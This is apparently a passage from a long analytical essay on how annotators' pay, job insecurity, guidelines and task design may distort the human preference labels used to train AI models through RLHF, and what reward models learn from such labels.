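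Reflection can also fail because the standards a person reflects with have adapted too. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wishes she had no such disobedient wants. On reflection, she may side with obedience. Friedman's point is that her reluctance may be more her own than the principle she judges it by. This is a problem for any definition of values that relies on what a person would stand by on reflection, including the one used here. If Jayamma concluded on reflection that men deserve more, a collector would still have to ask where that principle came from, and could keep asking the same about each further answer.

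The tests also change one circumstance at a time, while Jayamma faced several. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. If the kiln's owner offered her a promotion with longer hours, she might turn it down because nobody else would cook dinner, and he might conclude that women at his kiln don't want to be promoted.

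## Paid annotators and the labels they are paid for

The brick kiln's owner could ask Jayamma what she wants without paying her for the answer, but AI companies pay annotators for theirs. The companies or their contractors also decide which answers are good enough to pay for, so an annotator has a reason to work out what the client would choose, even when she would choose something else.

### From the screening test to the finished ranking

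*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data supplier, to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers labelled some examples themselves and gave the same examples to candidates. They set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels, both on which texts were sensitive and on which outputs were better. They also scored candidates' replies to delicate requests and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

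Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers can bias the data even if every label is sincere. A candidate who honestly ranks outputs differently from the researchers is less likely to get the job and contribute her preferences to the dataset.

Suppose a contractor who passed the test gets a customer's request to summarise a news article. Her instructions are to judge whether each summary is helpful, truthful and harmless. She rates each one from 1 to 7, answers questions such as whether it gives harmful advice, and then ranks between four and nine summaries from best to worst. Ranking four summaries produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, all of which are used to train the reward model. If a case puzzles her, she can ask the researchers in a shared chat room. Usually nobody else ranks the same summaries.

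OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two outputs in opposite orders without changing her mind about either output. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and that the contractors' preferences reflected the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid.

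OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers. This group had not taken the screening test and produced no training data. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. The screening test therefore doesn't seem to have caused the main result. But both groups did paid work for the same client, so comparing them can't show what effect the pay had.

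*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the contractors had evidently either learned the researchers' preferences or shared them from the start.

Developers have also selected annotators in other ways. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose people who wrote well, and another team relied on a "super group" of annotators who often agreed with experts. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts as a standard criterion for which annotators to keep.

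The work has since grown and become more specialised. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their submissions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist it calls Katya. After she lost her content marketing work to AI, Mercor, a company that sells training data, offered her a job. An AI interviewed her, and she had to install monitoring software on her computer.

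On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. AI companies now spend heavily on such criteria because chatbots trained on simple ratings learned to sound clever but weren't reliable enough. Her next assignment, rating chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone, was closer to the older kind of work. OpenAI's first contractors could ask the researchers what they wanted, but Katya's managers referred only to "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training.

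### How clients decide what to accept

*The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people in the US who had commissioned data work through sites such as Mechanical Turk. Of these *requesters*, 38 worked on research and 14 on commercial products. A member of the research team and 51 of their graduate students did the interviews between November 2022 and January 2023. They found interviewees partly through their own contacts, so the study is better at showing which practices exist than how common they are.

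Few requesters knew much about the people they hired. Eleven set pay by estimating how long a task would take and applying the local minimum wage, while another eleven chose an arbitrary amount. Requesters often screened workers by the share of their past tasks that other clients had approved. One requester thought anything above 95% was good, another required 98% and a third 99%. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also required 99% in one of its experiments.

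These thresholds make a rejection cost far more than the fee for one task. To stay at 99%, a worker needs 99 approved tasks for every rejection, and even at 95% she needs 19. Rothschild and colleagues point out that workers sometimes take very low-paid tasks just to rebuild their ratings.

Some requesters rejected work that was finished too quickly or showed a suspicious pattern, such as choosing the first option every time. Others compared a worker's answers with their own, or with the answer that most workers gave. Such comparisons make sense for counting the cars in a photograph, but on a question of taste they penalise anyone with an unusual opinion.

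Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, three people judge each pair, and the client pays $1 to each person who sides with the majority. If the other two answer honestly, an annotator who prefers B has a 51% chance of being paid for marking B (1 − 0.7², the probability that at least one of the others also marks B) and a 91% chance of being paid for marking A. Honesty costs her 40 cents on average, even though the client has no view about which answer is better. If half the people who prefer B start marking A to be safe, 85% of labels will favour A, and honesty will cost the remaining dissenters 70 cents on average. The client will see agreement rise and may conclude that quality has improved.

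Many annotators have work rejected at some point, even though few clients reject any. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a finding that 94% of crowdworkers have had a client reject their work or fail to pay for it. In *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021), workers recorded rejections by only ten of 72 clients, but four of those ten rejected more than a quarter of the work. A worker who takes jobs from many clients will probably work for one who rejects that much eventually, and she may not know in advance which client it will be.

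### What an honest label costs

Suppose an annotator earns $1 for each accepted task. She prefers answer B but thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewer wants A. Marking A earns her 80 cents on average and marking B earns her 20 cents, so marking the answer she prefers costs her an average of 60 cents, not counting any risk to her account.

To include that risk, let q be the chance that the reviewer wants A and w the pay for the task. Let h be the chance that a rejection leads the company to close her account, and L what she would lose if it did. Marking B instead of A raises the chance of rejection from 1 − q to q, which is an increase of 2q − 1. Each rejection costs her w + hL, so

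cost of candour = (2q − 1)(w + hL)

Two annotators both prefer B. One has savings and another job, so losing the account would cost her $300. The other has neither and would lose $3,000 before she found new work. For both, w is $1 and h is one in a thousand.

| Chance that the reviewer wants A | Cost of candour with savings and other work | Cost of candour without them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
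| 65% | $0.39 | $1.20 |
| 80% | $0.78 | $2.40 |
| 95% | $1.17 | $3.60 |

If each would give up $1 to avoid a dishonest label, the annotator with savings marks B until she is about 88% sure that the reviewer wants A, while the other switches to A at 62.5%. A dollar also matters more to someone whose rent is due, which would widen the gap. When their labels differ, the company would see a disagreement about the answers, even though both annotators think B is better and only their finances differ.

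The first row of the table shows that an annotator who has no idea what the reviewer wants gains nothing by giving an insincere label. Vague standards may therefore help keep labels honest, although they also lead to careless mistakes and make workers anxious. Guidelines, feedback and past rejections help annotators predict the reviewer's answer, which makes it easier, on questions of taste, to give that answer instead of their own.

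Clients could lower the cost of honesty by checking less of the work. If a client reviews two tasks in nine and pays for the rest automatically, and the annotator can't tell which two, the $2.40 falls to 53 cents. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which people on Prolific chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were hidden checks. The researchers picked checks for which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. Such checks catch people who aren't reading without penalising an unusual opinion on a close call, as long as annotators know that close calls won't count against them.

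*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls comparison with experts the industry's main form of quality control and proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead. An annotator with a firm minority opinion would pass that test, but so would one who always guessed what the client wanted. The change would therefore remove a penalty for honest disagreement with experts, but it would not detect annotators who defer to the client.

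### How much annotators have to lose

The largest recent survey of US data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union that represents Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435 a week, so the $3,000 in the example is about seven weeks' pay. The data job was the only job for 45% of respondents, and 25% relied on public assistance.

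About 31% said a company had suspended them, usually without pay. Only 14% thought their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. One worker's account disappeared for three months until a manager restored it, which made the worker suspect that an automated system had flagged it for no good reason.

The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The respondents included writers and content moderators as well as people who compare model outputs. The survey report has some inconsistencies, such as calling 31% "nearly a quarter". The survey is good evidence that many US data workers have little security, but weaker evidence of how many do.

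OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors had a very different result. All 19 respondents were glad they had done the work, and none disagreed that the pay was fair. Their jobs may well have been better, since they worked closely with researchers on a small project. But about half the team didn't respond, and those who did were giving feedback to the company that paid them. OpenAI said its accompanying demographic survey was anonymous, but some nationalities had only one respondent, who would have been easy to identify if both sets of questions were on the same form. The company and the union each got answers that suited them, but differences between the workforces could explain this as well as dependence could.

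*An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes fieldwork still in progress, with ten workers in China and Australia interviewed so far. Most do general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images, sometimes for as little as A$6 a day. Yang reports that US platforms usually pay when a worker submits a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after checking it. In the formula, payment on submission removes w from the cost of rejection but leaves hL, so the annotator without savings would still lose $1.80 by being candid at 80%. Yang's interviewees had few rights to appeal and did not know whether people or AI agents assessed their work. Some companies recruit disabled workers through local government schemes, partly because those workers have fewer other options and are less likely to leave.

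*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025 and asked participants to pass the survey on to others. About 71% had two or more jobs, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Fewer than 30 people probably answered the question about jobs, since 71% of 30 is not a whole number. Mushro is affiliated with an annotation company. A second job makes it easier to survive losing the first, but many of these annotators may have needed both because neither paid enough to live on.

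Freelancers who depend on public ratings have another reason to please clients. In interviews for *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), platform workers said they couldn't refuse unpaid extra work for fear of a bad review, and one said that even four stars out of five does damage on the freelancing site Fiverr. Complaining about conditions may be risky too. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relays a September 2025 Guardian report about contractors who rated Google's AI products. Other raters could reasonably have taken the firings as a warning, though the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

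Some annotators have far more freedom. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a doctoral student who earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions for OpenAI. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists median advertised rates in early December 2026 of $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform, for US residents with expertise in law, medicine or finance. But well-paid annotators can still depend on a client. Someone who earns $100 an hour from her only client may have more to lose than someone who earns $15 an hour from one of three clients. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates doing the better-paid work.

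### Too little time to have a preference

Poor working conditions can also make labels unreliable, even when annotators aren't deferring to anyone. A worker in the union's survey described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that might last three hours. That worker's label can't be a considered judgment of the whole video.

Contractors rating Google's Gemini could at first skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge. Android Authority reported in December 2024 that new rules prohibited this. A rater may therefore have to state a preference between two answers about chemistry without understanding either.

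International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that some contractors lost their places on ChatGPT projects for breaking a rule against using AI to complete evaluation tasks. It isn't clear whether they were short of time or just wanted easy money, but a label made this way may not record any person's preference.

### When following the client's standard is the job

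AI companies can reply that much of this misunderstands what annotators are hired to do. An exam marker who thinks the marking scheme is too strict still applies it, and the marks aren't meant to record the marker's opinions. Similarly, an annotator who prefers B but marks A because the guidelines favour it isn't misreporting, since the client asked her to apply the guidelines, not to give her own preference.

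*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In *prescriptive* annotation, the client writes down one standard and asks every annotator to apply it. In *descriptive* annotation, the client asks for annotators' own views, as a survey would. A social media company training a filter to enforce its hate speech policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

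To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question with only a short definition. Pairs in the first group agreed 74% of the time on average, about what would happen if 17 of the 20 gave the same answer to every post. Average agreement was 94% in the group with detailed guidelines and 73% in the group with the short definition.

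The experiment shows that guidelines can make people label posts in a way that no longer reflects their differences of opinion, but not that anyone's opinion changed. The third group's result suggests that a client who asks annotators to apply its own standard but barely explains it will mostly get their personal views. *CrowdWorkSheets* argues instead that workers facing ambiguous instructions tend to judge from the client's standpoint. Both could be right if people guess at the client's wishes mainly when they expect a penalty for getting them wrong, but Röttger and colleagues did not test penalties.

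The companies' reply succeeds when the guidelines determine the label and the company claims only that its model follows them. If the company publishes the guidelines, the public can object to them. The reply fails when the company presents the same labels as evidence of what people want. It is also weaker in cases the guidelines don't cover, which Röttger and colleagues think are inevitable.

InstructGPT mixed the two approaches in its instructions. It told contractors to rank truthful and harmless outputs above helpful ones in most cases, which is prescriptive. For borderline cases it asked "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which invites a personal preference. A contractor could reasonably give her own answer or the one she thought the typical customer or the researchers would give, and the finished ranking does not record which she gave.

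How a client treats disagreement between annotators often shows what it is really collecting. In prescriptive work, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, so it makes sense to review and correct labels. In descriptive work, the client may want to learn about the disagreement itself. A client who asks for personal opinions and then rejects unusual ones is paying people to hide the information it asked for. A worker on Outlier, another annotation platform, complained to the union's researchers that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective".

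High accuracy targets can have the same effect. One worker in the union's survey had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the responses she rated. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time on the InstructGPT comparisons. If her tasks were as open to disagreement, she could hardly have reached 97% by giving her own opinion and would have had to learn the reviewers' opinions.

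*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label rests on. This would help separate the two kinds of label, since a blank entry would show where an annotator had relied on her own judgment. A worker who feared rejection might cite a doubtful guideline rather than leave the entry blank, so the client would also have to promise not to penalise blanks.

Röttger and colleagues say that purely descriptive annotation takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the right population to capture the range of opinion on a single item. Usually only one person ranked each set of InstructGPT outputs. Annotators may also be reluctant to reveal much about themselves. When *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators to judge fairness in light of their own social position, some worried about privacy and some put in less effort to avoid the emotional strain.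 An annotator's account links her to her labels, just as the road workers' signatures linked them to their answers, so annotators rarely have the protection that a secret ballot under the Struksnes safeguards gives workers when their employer polls them.

### Evidence about conditions, but little about labels

Researchers know much more about how annotators live and work than about how those conditions affect their labels. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, concludes that clients' and managers' categories "profoundly" shape workers' judgments. This conclusion is persuasive for the image labelling observed in the fieldwork, where clients set the categories, but the study does not measure how often annotators prefer one chatbot answer and select another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that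 stress could distort preference labels, but acknowledges that most of the evidence on stress comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied annotators' job security and then compared their preference labels. In the closest experiments, Röttger and colleagues varied the guidelines but not the pay or the risk of rejection, and Mummolo and Peterson offered a 25-cent bonus. The bonus changed some Mechanical Turk workers' answers, but those workers stood to gain a little money, whereas an annotator may fear losing her income.

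An AI company could run such an experiment cheaply by telling half its annotators that it would pay for every careful answer, and the other half that it would pay only when a reviewer agreed. Both groups would compare the same outputs, including some pairs for which the guidelines suggested one answer but didn't clearly require it. If labels were independent, about 1,570 labels on these pairs from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share choosing the suggested answer. Labels from the same person tend to be similar, so the experiment might need several times as many. For comparison, InstructGPT's reward model alone used rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

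The company could also guarantee some annotators three months' work regardless of their answers. If these annotators chose the hinted answer less often than those who could lose their accounts at any time, job insecurity would be the likely cause of the difference. Without experiments like these, researchers have to look for signs of problems in the labels themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this by testing how consistent annotators are.

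## What preference datasets record and what a model learns from them

Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, who scored the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" No client would want such inconsistent scores, and it is hard to say what value they could express. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no preference to distort, and that developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine people's answers.

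### Answers with no opinion behind them

The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked people the same political question months apart, many gave answers close to random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

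A *constructed preference* is a judgment that someone forms when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a scale that annotators misread. A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what she does.

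To see how often each occurs among unstable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had given the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, scored 89 and 15 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
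| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

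The researchers sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine such a preference. They could imagine one for the question about Kanye West, where a neutral answer may seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. The link they report between content and category therefore comes partly from their method. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases don't show that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes.

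It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The main analysis found score gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates, or 20%. But the two replies were identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the others the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. A robustness check with many more pairs gives a rate of 55%. Larger datasets used to train commercial models can't resolve this, because they seldom include two ratings of the same output by the same person.

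### The same request in different words

The other dataset is from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for one about trafficking children. Participants were asked to follow their own values, which makes this descriptive annotation.

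Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 71% of cases a participant's two ratings were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

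The averages matter more than this extreme case because they show which differences cancel out. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, although 22% of participants rated them more than 30 points apart. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. With more ratings, the disagreements about the app question would average out, but a model trained on the reactor ratings would learn that one wording is less dangerous.

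That is an error only if the two requests are equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. A participant who read "Maximize reactor power output" as an engineer's aim and ignoring alarms as sabotage could have had a reason for at least part of the gap.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects a dataset's conclusions, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each annotator. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so they compared ratings of different requests on the same theme, such as harm to children or privacy. Three language models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each person who had rated at least five requests on a theme, they calculated

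inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of her ratings in random sets of requests

A ratio well below 1 means that she gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of a weak or absent preference. Most annotators averaged below 1, so even by this measure most had some structure in their views.

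The paper's main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

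To get majority judgments, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two counts, 28, or 18.7%. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some results, especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately drew about two-thirds of the requests from the middle of the harm scale.

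The filter may also remove the people who read most carefully. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, from benign to clearly harmful, and then chose 150 with a spread of harm levels and topics. Suppose five requests about children range from a parent's safety question to a predator's. One annotator rates all five at 90 because the topic alarms her, so her ratings have a variance of 0. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. If the second annotator's ratings vary about as much across the whole dataset, her ratio is about 1, and the filter would drop her and keep the first.

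This could also explain why the consistent annotators were stricter. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and her average harm rating was −0.65, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But someone who condemns every request on a sensitive topic will also have a low ratio and a high average, while someone who makes distinctions will have a high ratio and a low average. Having people rate the same requests again a week later would help distinguish the two explanations.

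Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They also found that age, education, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter would probably not remove one social group more than others. Dependence could still matter despite the result for income, since a person on a low income may not need this particular work.

### Changing the screen, the rule or the rater

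Labels also change with the layout of a task. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether posts were hateful or offensive. Some answered on one screen and others on two successive screens, and the layout significantly changed their labels. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as the task went on.

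In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked labels that the researchers presented as AI-generated. They corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the wrong one. Some of them apparently accepted labels to save effort, which can look like deference. People who said they were sceptical of AI did better, which fits deference more closely than saving effort.

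Developers can also change labels on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used a driving game that awarded fixed points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People compared two short routes, one of which might collect more points while the other showed better decisions. The researchers could get people to judge by either standard by showing them the relevant numbers or training them to apply it. Rewording the question was sometimes enough. People's stated preferences changed even though the game's scoring did not. Annotators may therefore give consistent labels because they have learned a rule well, whether or not they would have chosen it.

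Annotators' choices may also change over weeks of work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a proposal dated September 2026, suggests that people under prolonged strain may start to favour replies that immediately comfort and validate the user and delay advice. If a company records who made each label and when, an auditor could check whether a person's choices drift during a session and whether the drift follows a run of distressing prompts. The auditor could also check whether many raters' choices shift together after a change in the rules or workload. The hypothesis would look weaker if choices stayed stable once the auditor had accounted for topic, model version and rule changes.

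Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In the proposal's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1. Their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The 0.1 correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among people who label data for RLHF.

The proposal has no data from raters yet. Its planned pilot would test its measures of comfort and validation on replies from three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. The proposal acknowledges that the pilot can't show what strain does to people, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training. An audit of raters could reveal an annotator who began to defer after a rejection, but not one who had deferred since her first day.

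### How labels become a reward

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a score, u. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For a single pair of answers, the best fit is the gap at which the predicted chance equals p, the share of labels that favour A. Solving the formula for the gap gives

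u_A − u_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that annotators value B more than A by 0.5. If they answer honestly, 38% of labels favour A, and the model learns a gap of 0.5 in favour of B. Now suppose that they think the client favours A, so they add 1 to A's score. A's score minus B's is now −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so 62% of labels favour A, and the model learns a gap of 0.5 in favour of A.

More labels only make the wrong answer more precise. The standard error of the estimated gap is

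1 / √(np(1 − p))

With 100 labels the standard error is 0.21, so a 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 10,000 labels the interval narrows to 0.46 to 0.54, but A's lead in the annotators' real view is still −0.5. Testing the model on new labels from the same people would not expose the mistake, because those labels would also favour A 62% of the time.

If only one label in five came from someone who added the extra point, A would get about 43% of labels. The reward model would still score B higher, but by 0.3 instead of 0.5. The error can also spread to requests that no annotator has seen. If A is the more cautious answer and annotators add a point whenever they notice caution, the reward model may learn to give cautious answers higher scores on those requests too.

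The next stage of training can make the error larger. The language model learns to produce answers with high rewards, but a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result multiplies the original odds of A over B by

e^((u_A − u_B)/β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.25. A model trained on the honest labels would write A in 12% of the cases where it wrote one of the two. A model trained on the deferential labels would do so in 88%, even though the annotators favoured A only 62% of the time.

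### Why consistency tests miss deference

An annotator who always picks what she thinks the client wants will usually pick the same answer a month later, or when the options are reordered or the wording changes. As long as she can still tell what the client wants, her labels therefore look like genuine preferences and pass every consistency test proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues. They acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent even if the developer meant something else.

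Weighting annotators by consistency, which their appendix suggests as an option, could even give deference more influence. Suppose 100 people compare A and B. The two answers are close, so the 85 who answer honestly each mark B 62% of the time and A 38% of the time. The other 15 always mark A for the client's sake. With equal weights, A gets about 47% of the labels and B wins. Weighting by consistency would count the 15 more heavily because their answers never vary, and that could make A win.

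The developer then repeats the comparison and weights people by how often they give the same answer twice. The deferential annotators always do. An honest annotator does so with a probability of 0.62² + 0.38², or 0.53. A's weighted share is

(15 + 0.53 × 0.38 × 85) / (15 + 0.53 × 85) ≈ 53%

so A wins. The honest annotators have a real but weak preference, yet their 53% is close to the 50% that the appendix treats as a likely sign of a non-attitude. A test that included easier comparisons would treat them more fairly, but the deferential annotators would still score at least as well.

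Repeated items are still worth using because they detect carelessness cheaply. In one of the paper's examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But if annotators learn that their pay depends on answering repeated items consistently, they have a reason to adopt a simple rule, and choosing whatever the client seems to prefer is an easy rule to remember.

### Designs that could reveal deference

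When a developer repeats a question under different conditions to test consistency, it could also vary who annotators are told is asking. Suppose it randomly assigned annotators to two real clients, one known to favour answers like A and the other answers like B. If annotators value B more by 0.5 and add 1 for whichever answer their client favours, A scores 0.5 higher than B in the first group and 1.5 lower in the second. Annotators would then prefer A in 62% of labels from the first group and 18% from the second.

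The average of the two gaps, −0.5, is what the annotators themselves think, and half the distance between the gaps, 1, is the weight they give to the client. This assumes that both clients have equally strong effects, which may be false if one is better known or offers more work. The difference between the groups would still show that the client's identity mattered, provided both clients gave the same instructions. Otherwise, the annotators might be following different guidelines.

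The experiment suggested in the previous section would test for fear of rejection more directly. A company would pay some annotators regardless of their answers and others only if a reviewer agreed. Companies could also check their existing records to see whether an annotator's labels move towards the reviewer's choices after a rejection. That would be weaker evidence, because a rejection can also teach the annotator what the guidelines mean.

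No published annotation study appears to have randomly varied who requested the labels, or to have compared preference labels under guaranteed and conditional pay. Researchers still often describe annotators deferring to clients. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that workers in precarious jobs put compliance with clients ahead of their honest judgment to avoid losing money. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate computer-generated humour, makes a similar point about crowdworkers who hope for more work. These reviews make deference plausible, but they do not measure how many labels it changes.

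The closest experiments varied how people's answers would be used. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people decide whether to accept proposed splits of small sums of money, and told some of them that their choices would train an AI to play the game. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when this cost them money.

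Nobody had told the participants what to teach the AI, so they weren't following a client's instructions. They may have shown it how they thought people should behave, which could be closer to their values than their ordinary choices are. They may also have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness. In both cases, what they thought their answers were for would have affected how they answered.

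The change persisted after the researchers told participants that their choices no longer trained the AI. If a test of deference had the same annotators work for one client and then the other, habits from the first job could carry over and hide part of the effect, so separate groups would be safer.

In another experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), researchers told some participants that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's advice. Everyone's pay depended only on getting the answers right. When the AI's answer differed from their first answer, participants who didn't expect a review switched to it 79% of the time. Those who expected one switched about seven percentage points less often and got fewer answers right. They apparently gave up some money to avoid looking too reliant on the AI. The effect could be larger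 for an annotator whose reviewer can cut off her work.

Even a well-run experiment would miss annotators who have adopted the client's judgment as their own. After months of applying the client's guidelines, an annotator may sincerely prefer the cautious answer and choose it no matter who asks or how she is paid. To detect that change, the client would need to collect her opinions before she read the guidelines, in a way that couldn't affect whether she got the job.

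## Users' ratings of the assistant they rely on

AI companies also train models on ratings from their users. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings to train models and to decide which versions to release. Users earn nothing for rating answers, and nobody rejects their ratings. Most could switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, so they have much less reason than annotators to tell the company what it wants to hear.

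Some users would find it harder to leave. They are used to how one model answers and have learned how to word requests for it. Some have built their work around it. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, mentions creative workflows and accessibility tools that people had designed for one version of ChatGPT. Others are emotionally attached. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind of dependence, analyzed conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's summary reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. One user with severe reliance asked whether to shower or eat first. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. The rates are per conversation, so someone who has many conversations can be counted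 many times.

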